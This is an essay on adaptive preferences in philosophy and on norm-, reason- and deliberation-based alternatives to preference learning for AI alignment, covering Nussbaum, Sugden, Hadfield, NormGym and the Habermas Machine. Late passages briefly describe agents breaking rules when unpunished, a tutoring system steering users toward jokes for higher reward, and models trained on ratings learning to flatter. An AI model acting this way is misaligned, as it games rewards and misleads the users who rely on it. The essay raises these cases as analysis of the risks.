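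Nussbaum judges what people accept against a list of central capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and safe from violence. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and she saw this as just how things were. By Nussbaum's standard, her acceptance is not harmless, though giving up on opera is.

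A fasting monk is a hard case for Nussbaum's list because he seems to accept less than it requires. Nussbaum can allow for him because she wants governments to guarantee the opportunity to eat well and leave people free to decline it. The monk has food available, while the malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh did not. Those women hadn't complained about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them about health. They then demanded clean water and were happy with the changes. Nussbaum treats this as some support for her list, though Bob also approved of how he had changed once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

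Outsiders can easily mistake a choice among bad options for an adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, gives her example of a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. She doesn't prefer the risk, but accepts it because she could lose both her income and her physical safety if she angers him. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a related point in defence of preference theories, arguing that critics have misunderstood what such theories mean by a preference. It also argues that if wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, it is easy to see why poor women are badly off.

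A reward model trained on people's choices can learn only how they rank the options they had. If Vasanti's choices were between staying with her husband and leaving with no income, the model would score staying above leaving with no income. Her choices would provide no evidence of how she ranks either option against leaving with a job and somewhere to live. Breakey adds that Vasanti hated the abuse and was resigned to it, but never came to prefer it. An assistant could therefore try to end the abuse without overriding anything she wanted.

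### Whether the person endorses it

Perhaps a preference is someone's own if they would stand by it after thinking it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* traces an influential version of this idea to Harry Frankfurt, who held that a desire is autonomous when the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes fails this test. Amy passes, and so does the philosopher who gave up on opera, if she is glad she did.

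The Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill, is a problem for the test. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his career, and counts her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. When she reflects on this arrangement, she approves of it completely. But if her upbringing taught her to defer, it may also have taught her to approve of deferring, in which case her approval is not an independent check. A hypnotist could produce the same result by implanting both a desire and approval of it.

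In John Christman's version, the test is instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she thought about how she came to have it. This test handles the hypnotist case, since most people would be appalled to learn of him. It works less well for a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. Paul Benson, criticizing an earlier version of Christman's test, argued that she wouldn't have resisted this idea even if she had watched herself acquire it.

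The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more demanding kind of reflection. A person's "true" preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind includes. If it includes freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi's test gives the right answer for Vasanti, but only because he has added a view about how people ought to live. An assistant would also have to guess what its user would want in a condition nobody has ever been in.

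### Whether it would survive without the pressure

Taking the pressure away worked well for Tom, the junior lawyer who stayed late when his manager could see him, but it is harder when the pressure comes from an entire social order. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, Sunstein (2016) quotes the historian Gordon Wood on colonial America, where people of low rank had a "down look" and willingly walked while gentlefolk rode. Some may have accepted their place, while others may have kept quiet for fear of punishment. If the gentlefolk had all left, those who feared punishment would have started riding the next day, but those who accepted their place might have kept walking for years.

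A preference can therefore outlast the pressure that made it, as Amy's did. It can also disappear with the pressure and still be worth having. Someone who has given up drinking may stay sober partly because his friends would be disappointed if he drank. If he moved to a city where nobody knew him, he might start again. Most people would still say that he wants to be sober, and he would probably agree, which is why he values those friends.

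The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to remove social influence more thoroughly. He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, without praise, punishment or anyone's authority. He thought this would remove aversions that people pick up only from their culture, such as a dislike of marrying someone of another race. But as Nussbaum points out, an untaught child might also lack a concern for the poor or a love of free speech, so if the test removes every desire that a culture had to teach, it removes these too.

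Efforts to undo pressure also influence people. Nussbaum quotes a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who makes videos of women doing new and brave things, so that other women gain the confidence to try them. Violent pornography can also change what women expect of themselves. Nussbaum doubts that we could use any purely formal rule to accept one kind of video and reject the other. We have to judge that confidence is good for people and that expecting abuse is not.

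### Relational autonomy

All these difficulties come from looking for the part of a person that society didn't make. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy think a preference can be thoroughly social and still entirely one's own, because autonomy means governing one's own life, and people learn to do that from parents, teachers and friends. They ask instead whether someone's relationships help her to think, object and change her mind, or prevent her from doing so.

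Andrea Westlund suggests that a woman can autonomously accept even a subordinate role if she is prepared to answer for it when others challenge her. Suppose a friend challenges a wife who defers to her husband, and she explains that she does so because of her faith and responds to the objections. Another wife who defers can only repeat that her husband knows best. The two may make the same choices and have had similar childhoods, but only the first is answerable for her choice in this sense. An assistant could look for this answerability in conversation, though it would have to avoid mistaking shyness or poor English for a lack of reasons.

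Other relational accounts make good social conditions part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana argues that people who lack real power over the main decisions in their lives are not autonomous, whatever their state of mind. On her view, two women with the same thoughts and the same skill at reflecting on them could differ in autonomy because one has a violent husband.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, thinks this second family of accounts backfires. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overruling people. If oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, they have less protection against being overruled, most likely by people with more power. An assistant built on such an account would question a poor woman's requests more than a rich man's, and would do so in the name of her freedom. Oshana has replied that bad conditions reduce people's autonomy,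 not the definition. That is less true when a company builds the definition into a product, because the definition then affects how the product treats people.

### Preferences about other people

The preferences discussed so far have mostly concerned the person's own life. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished these personal preferences from external ones, which are about what other people should have or do. Suppose a town of 100 people can build a theatre or a swimming pool. 45 people want to see plays, 35 want to swim, and 20 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 45 to 35. If it also counts external preferences, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin objected that this gives the swimmers' wishes extra weight because other people think well of them.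 In the same way, counting preferences based on contempt reduces the weight of the wishes of people whom others despise.

Sen found a conflict between external preferences and personal liberty. Two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

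If each man decides about his own reading, then Lewd reading the book beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so if unanimous preferences count, Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it. Every outcome loses to another. The problem disappears if we ignore what each man wants the other to read, because then Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't.

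Harsanyi wanted to exclude a narrower set of preferences, the antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so the hostile part of someone's personality should not count. This is easy to accept for sadism but harder for resentment. If Jayamma had come to resent the men at the kiln for earning more, Nussbaum would have called that progress, but Harsanyi might have excluded it. He could reply that he would exclude only her ill will and still count her wish for equal pay. A reward model trained on her choices can't easily separate the two, since either could lead her to make a choice that narrows the pay gap.

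Not all positional wishes are malicious. Everyone who asks an assistant to improve a job application wants to be ranked above the other applicants, and an assistant that excluded such wishes would have to refuse. Filtering them out for one person at a time doesn't help either. If only Ana's assistant ignores her wish to keep up with Ben, he gets the watch and she falls behind. Conformist wishes are usually even more innocent. A man who likes yellow suits may want to wear black to a funeral because everyone else will, and an assistant that removed the other mourners' influence would choose yellow for him.

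The largest loss from Dworkin's and Ng's filters is care and loyalty. The economist Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, where it makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. Suppose a man would give £1,000 for his estranged sister's operation, though he will never learn how it went and giving the money won't make him any happier. Ng's rule gives his wish no weight. That is defensible when a government is adding up everyone's welfare, because the sister's health is already in the total, and counting it again through her brother would favour people with loving relatives. But an assistant that serves only the brother takes her welfare into account only through his concern for her, so ignoring that concern leaves her out entirely. The filters therefore suit public decisions far better than personal assistants.

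### The case for leaving preferences alone

Anyone who filters other people's preferences has to claim to know better than they do, and the record of such claims is poor. Khader's reasons for caution apply even if oppressed people have not chosen freely. She cites Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because their families' income depends on a shrine whose appeal depends on the women's visible purity. Ending the practice would take away their living. People who seem mistaken about their own interests have often noticed a consequence that an outsider missed. Overriding them also destroys information, because their resistance is often the first sign that a reform is going wrong.

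The economist Robert Sugden goes further and rejects purifying preferences altogether. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in 2016 that economists who correct people's choices assume that each person contains a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that removing the errors would reveal this agent's consistent preferences. But a customer might pick cake when the cafeteria displays cake first and fruit when it displays fruit first, even if she knows all about sugar and has made no mistake in reasoning. She feels like eating whatever she sees first, and there may be no truer preference for an economist to recover.

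In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes valuing opportunity instead. He argues that people have reason to want the chance to get whatever they may turn out to want, as long as those they deal with agree, and that they needn't first show that the want is consistent or wise. A person can regard both the cake and the fruit as her own choices without anyone having to work out which one reflects her real self. The proposal also addresses deprivation, since Sugden can say that Vasanti's situation was bad because she had so few options, without finding any defect in what she wanted.

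Sugden's view is persuasive about requests that mainly affect the person making them. It is less helpful when an assistant must decide what to mention first, just as the cafeteria has to put something at the front. It also offers little protection if the assistant has shaped the choice it then respects, which is the problem that influenceable reward functions raise. And a developer who trains a model on people's choices does more than respect those choices, because the model applies what it learns to other people.

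Breakey's account suggests a way to avoid this last problem while keeping much of the anti-paternalist case. He holds that an adaptive preference can be a good reason for someone to give or withhold consent to what happens to her, but a bad reason for deciding what opportunities other people get. If Jayamma had asked for help with a letter accepting her wages, an assistant should have written it, perhaps after mentioning that the men earned more. But its developer should not have treated her request as evidence that women at other kilns want lower pay.

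### One request, several verdicts

Meera, an accountant, asks an assistant to write a short message withdrawing her name from consideration for a promotion. Suppose the extra pay and responsibility are worth 5 to her, and three considerations each count 2 against the promotion. She began to think the job would be dull only after the firm had passed her over twice. Her husband's parents, who look after her children, disapprove of wives who earn more than their husbands. She would also like her friend Leila to get the job. The total is −1, so she withdraws.

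| Test | What it finds | Should Meera withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| How the preference arose | "Dull" is sour grapes, so remove it: total +1 | No |
| Whether it accepts too little | Her present job is safe and decently paid | Yes |
| Whether she endorses it | She has thought it over and stands by it | Yes |
| Whether it would survive without the pressure | If the parents didn't object, the total would be +1 | No |
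| Relational autonomy, as answerability | She can explain her reasons to a critic | Yes |
| Relational autonomy, as good conditions | She can't apply without risking her childcare | Unclear; improve her options first |
| Excluding external preferences | Remove her wish for Leila to have the job: total +1 | No |
| Sugden's opportunity view | She asked for the message and it is hers to send | Yes |

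Removing any one of the three considerations reverses the answer, so the result would depend more on the designer's choice of filter than on anything about Meera. Excluding her wish to help Leila is plainly wrong, since Dworkin's rule was for public decisions and this is a kindness to a friend. The case for excluding the parents' disapproval is stronger, because it comes with a threat to her childcare. But the threat is real, and a message written without considering it would leave Meera to deal with the consequences.

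The strongest case for writing the message is that she endorses it and doesn't need the job to live decently. If she had mentioned the childcare, the assistant could also ask whether other arrangements would change her mind, and then do as she says. But it would probably know none of this. To run all the tests, it would have to question her about her career, her friendships and her husband's parents before writing a three-line message to her manager.

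## Norms, reasons and deliberation as alternatives to individual preferences

A good human secretary could write Meera's message without asking about her in-laws. Withdrawing from a promotion is Meera's decision, and a secretary's job is to help her carry it out, perhaps after checking that she is sure. Some researchers conclude that an AI should learn standards like this one instead of a ranking of what each person wants. They look for them in agreements about the AI's role, in people's reasons for their choices, in the conduct a community approves or punishes, and in discussion among the people affected.

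### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most alignment methods wrongly treat preferences as static and asocial. People's preferences drift over time, and they also change as people learn, reflect and deliberately take up new ways of life. Many preferences are also socially constituted, such as a parent's wish for a child to do well.

An AI could account for learning by aiming at what a person would want with better information, but not all changes in preference come from learning. For example, someone who joins a monastery may want different things before and after, without having been misinformed at either time.

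The usual way to account for social preferences is a recursive utility function, in which one person's utility includes another's. Suppose the Deferential Wife's utility is her own outcome plus 0.8 times her husband's utility. Moving to another city for his career is a loss of 3 for her and a gain of 5 for him. Her utility changes by −3 + 0.8 × 5 = 1, so she moves. If he gave her utility the same weight in return, hers would rise by about 2.8, but she would still rank all possible moves in the same order. We therefore can't tell from her ranking whether he cares about her, or from the 0.8 whether her concern for him comes from love, faith or fear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a model still treats preferences as the final authority. An AI that relied on it could not reason about whether her husband's influence on her is good.

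They propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and puts the user's lasting values ahead of a passing request. A good assistant also respects other people, so it would write Meera's message but not a false complaint about Leila's rivals.

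Developers could keep collecting comparisons even if they aimed to align AI with standards instead of preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters which answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and people can judge this about answers they don't want, just as someone can pick the better of two wheelchairs without needing either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that existing methods already align AI with standards, although researchers describe them as satisfying preferences. On this reading, a reward model is a rough estimate of a standard, and the raters' choices are evidence about that standard.

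They use contractualism to decide what the standards should be. This family of moral theories justifies a rule by showing that the people it affects could agree to it, or could not reasonably reject it. One of their examples is an AI that generates copyrighted short stories. Suppose 95 readers would each gain 1 unit of benefit from it and five authors would each lose 10. The readers would win a vote by 95 to 5, and the net gain would be 45. But the authors have a reasonable complaint, so a contractualist might give them a veto.

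Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see practical advantages. Nobody has to build an AI that impartially serves all of humanity, which no company or government has much incentive to do. People who disagree about how to rank every possible outcome may still agree on a few limits.

Readers and authors won't always agree. Readers might reasonably reject the authors' veto, for example if it also covered writers who died decades ago. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow rules that people would agree to if they bargained, even if they never have. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, each person can use their own system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are large, but hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

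The second reply is convincing for an assistant that plans meals. The first requires someone to predict what authors and readers would accept, and a developer making that prediction could easily conclude that everyone would have agreed to the developer's own plan.

### Recording people's reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the companies, markets and governments that use AI. It describes a user who wants meaningful connection with other people. A recommender system records this wish as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. These figures don't show whether the user has made a friend or just kept scrolling.

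Some critics argue that preference models reduce social meanings to private utilities. At a concert, clapping is how people express appreciation. A preference model can represent clapping as rewarding in itself or as a way for the concertgoer to get some other benefit, but neither explanation includes the fact that clapping means thanks. An AI that had learned only the reward wouldn't know that she would rather wave her hands in the air for a deaf performer, as many audiences do.

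Stigler and Becker could answer that her utility function contains "expressing appreciation", and that she produces it by clapping or waving. That would work, but the economist would have to know what each gesture means. Edelman and colleagues argue that other repairs to preference models, such as excluding choices made under addiction, also rely on distinctions from outside the model.

They don't think writing values down in ordinary language is enough either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told only to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, because the instruction doesn't specify how helping relates to learning.

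Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call thick models of value. Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel" and "generous" thick because they both describe and evaluate, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "bad". In a thick model, something would count as a value only if it had the right structure. For example, it might have to matter as part of living well rather than as a means to something else, or it might have to correct a fault in an earlier value. The model would also record how values support one another, as when someone looks after their health to be there for their children. Edelman and colleagues compare this structure to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what people say.

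In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and these considerations were treated as their values. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. An algorithm combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

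The abortion case also shows that the structure isn't neutral. Some participants first gave a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", which says which choice is right. After reflection, they spoke of helping the girl connect her choice with her faith and conscience, which leaves the choice to her. Edelman and colleagues would say that the interview uncovered the value behind a slogan. But for some believers, obedience to scripture is the value, and a method that accepts only ways of paying attention can't represent it. The 89% shows that people accepted the procedure, which matters a good deal in a divided country, but they could have done so without noticing what it left out. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

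### Learning what a community accepts

A newcomer to a workplace learns how to behave by noticing what people do and what makes them frown, not by interviewing everyone about their values. In the talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that this ability holds human societies together. People need to share a classification of conduct into acceptable and unacceptable, and to expect others to respond to violations, but they don't need to want the same things. The classification may come from talk around a campfire or from a court. The response may be a fine, but more often it is criticism, mockery or a refusal to do business.

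Hadfield gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. A human worker who is also paid per box walks around the vase. She can imagine her employer docking her pay and her friends thinking her a fool, so she fills in a rule that her contract left out.

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this ability normative competence. A normatively competent agent has to detect disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. It should also be able to predict how people would judge an action nobody has tried, and know whom to ask when it can't tell.

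In one of the essay's cases, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a retailer based on price, quality and reliability. A local official sends a message urging the agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's criteria don't cover this. The essay proposes new bodies the agent could consult, made up of citizens or experts chosen by a democratic procedure rather than by an AI company. These bodies would write standards, supply training examples, and answer questions from agents as they arise during the agents' work. A trade association could set one up for its members, and a state could run one for questions of law.

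Competence alone might make an agent more dangerous, since an agent that predicts punishment well also knows when it can break a rule without being punished. The essay therefore adds normative compliance, following the community's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. It measures compliance by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed those rules. An agent that takes ten bribes and is punished for only one has an excess of ten.

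### Can current models do it?

Two experiments from Hadfield's research group and its collaborators suggest that models are much better at following norms than at discovering them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model as a newcomer in simple simulated settings, such as a café or a clothes shop, among other agents who knew a hidden rule. The newcomer had errands to do, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary, for example about which door to leave by or how a queue should bend, so that models couldn't rely on customs they had already learned. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to use what it had concluded to run new errands, designed so that the shortest route always broke the rule.

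| Newcomer | Errands finished without breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, and the human figure takes the best of about four attempts at each rule, so an average person may do worse. But the same model scored both 44.0% and 90.7%, and that gap shows that most of the difficulty lay in working out the rule.

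Models learned mainly from their own mistakes. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol incorrectly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after one of its own moves was penalized. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on new rules from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

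In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used conversation to reward an agent for following a community's hidden rule. The agent, a newcomer, answered difficult exam questions and could discuss them with two other agents, who replied "No response." unless its messages followed the rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers that only remembered earlier debates rarely learned the rule. Those with an added component that edited their messages to fit the community did better, though the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

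The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. Copying both is a sensible precaution when it has no drawback, and children do it too, though they copy a pointless action less when it has one. When Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and added habits such as opening with a sonnet, it kept copying, and both its accuracy and its rule-following fell steeply.

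Arbitrary rules make these tests harder than many real workplaces, where a model can rely on norms it has already learned, such as not reading a colleague's private letters. The tests are easier in other ways, because the rules never changed and violations drew an immediate, consistent response. Feedback in a real workplace can be delayed and indirect. For example, a colleague may say nothing for a month and then stop inviting the newcomer to meetings.

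### Discussion as a way of finding out

Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide, is meant to change some of their answers, but most preference learning treats a changed answer as noise.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a system to mediate group discussions. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate rules come from free discussion among equals. Small groups in the United Kingdom used it to discuss divisive topics such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

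1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner.
3. Members wrote critiques of the winning statement.
4. The system used the critiques to produce a revised statement.

The experiments' 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the AI's statement in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. More strikingly, groups were less divided after mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. The researchers found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population.

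Tessler and colleagues say that the machine prominently included dissenting voices instead of simply appealing to the majority. According to the Harvard summary, the AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' statements did, and did not differ significantly from them in including the minority's. So the machine doesn't seem to have produced agreement by leaving dissenters out.

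A group can also agree on a statement because its wording is vague. People who disagree about taxes could all endorse "childcare should be affordable and fairly funded". Training a reward model requires judgments about which of two specific answers is better, and such a statement doesn't help with those. Developers who want training data should therefore also ask the group to choose between specific options after the discussion.

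The Habermas Machine also doesn't replace preference learning, since its second model learned from people's rankings. It changes what people compare and how much they know about each other's views when they compare. Members write to the machine rather than talk to each other, which may lose some of the benefits of discussion. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

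### Before or after the discussion?

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether chatbots should write false excuses for missing work. Before a discussion 60 say yes, and afterwards 35 do. At least three explanations would fit:

- Someone pointed out that managers would stop believing honest excuses, and others found this convincing.
- Nobody wanted to look dishonest in front of the group.
- The mediator's first draft opposed the excuses and was well written.

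In the first case, the later answers are the better training target, because people by then know more about what the rule would do. In the second, the earlier answers are closer to what people privately think. In the third, the developer would be training one AI on opinions that another AI had produced.

The developer could ask for final answers in private, which should reduce participants' wish to look honest. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasted, as Kiley and Vaisey's third interview did. To test the mediator's influence, the developer could give similar groups different first drafts. If each group ended up agreeing with its own draft, the drafts would have influenced the result, as early downloads did in Music Lab.

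Which answers to use also depends on what the data is for. A rule about excuses applies to everyone, so people should hear how it affects others before they decide, and their answers after discussion are usually the better target if the checks turn up nothing worrying. A user's taste in jokes needs no such discussion, which might even spoil it. Developers should keep both sets of answers either way, because the difference between them is the only record of the discussion's effect. They have little evidence to guide them so far, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that little empirical work has tested how well language models support deliberation.

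### Bad norms and rival norms

An AI that learns a community's norms may learn bad ones. The young husbands in Riyadh mostly approved of women working outside the home but misjudged one another's views, so a rule against it could still be a social norm on Bicchieri's definition. An agent with perfect normative competence would then learn a rule that hardly anyone wanted. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) also accepts that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour.

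Defenders of norms have several replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI to follow standards that people would accept under fair conditions, which excludes many existing norms. Edelman and colleagues say that a thick model could represent the rejection of slavery as an improvement supported by reasons, whereas a preference model would represent it only as a change in tastes. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that legal institutions let a community change its rules without breaking up, as when legislatures began to require seatbelts or to make businesses serve customers of all races.

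The first two replies depend on a judgement about what is fair or better, just as Nussbaum's list of capabilities does. That is acceptable, but it means that observing a community isn't enough. The third reply works only where people harmed by a rule can get it changed. The essay also calls for AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that break the law. If millions of agents enforced an unjust norm as well, a person who defied it might find nobody willing to trade with her, and defiance is one of the ways norms change.

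Communities also overlap. Meera's in-laws think that a wife shouldn't earn more than her husband, her firm expects ambitious people to apply for promotion, and the law may forbid the firm to treat her differently because she is a woman. An assistant that follows "the norms" has to choose among these. According to the essay, higher institutions set limits on lower ones, as a constitution lets religious groups make many rules for their members but doesn't let them physically abuse children. This settles what the firm may do to Meera, but not whether her assistant should take her in-laws' side. The standard of a good assistant is more useful for that question because it leaves the decision to her.

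### Learning norms from people

Learning norms from people raises the same measurement problems as learning preferences from them. A rater who judges whether an answer is harmless may still be tired, or guessing what the company wants. When asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback could extract norms from people's heads, Hadfield agreed that people carry a model of them but said that norms keep changing, as those about mask-wearing did during the Covid pandemic. A stored model goes out of date, so an agent has to keep observing the norms.

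An agent that learns norms by watching others can miss a rule that everyone obeys. Nobody gets punished, so the agent sees only that people don't do something, not that it is forbidden. NormGym avoids this problem by ensuring that at least one agent in every community breaks the rule. Where everyone complies, a newcomer might have to ask about the norms or break one to discover it.

One advantage of asking about norms rather than tastes is that a researcher can check people's answers against each other. Everyone at Meera's firm can report what it expects, but only she can report what she wants. Comparing answers catches individual mistakes and insincerity, but it wouldn't catch an error that most people share, like the one in Riyadh.

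### Would a better reward model be enough?

A reward model might account for social context if it received the role, the setting and the local rules along with the prompt. It could score a false excuse highly when a rater answers as a user and poorly when she answers as a citizen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for systems with a limited job, but they think that for a general assistant this approach only combines solutions to several narrow problems. It may also give the AI an incentive to change the context. A tutoring system that earned higher scores as an entertainer than as a teacher could gain by steering pupils into asking for jokes.

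NormGym partly supports them, because the hard part there was finding the rule, and someone else has to find the local rules before a reward model can take them as input.

These proposals don't require new mathematics. Raters can compare two answers by how well they meet an agreed standard, and a developer can still fit the Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The proposals change what question raters answer, who decides on the standard, and what happens when users' preferences conflict with it. If users keep rating flattering answers higher, a developer who treats ratings as the target will train the AI to flatter, while one who treats them as evidence about what makes a good assistant can decide that they are poor evidence on this point.
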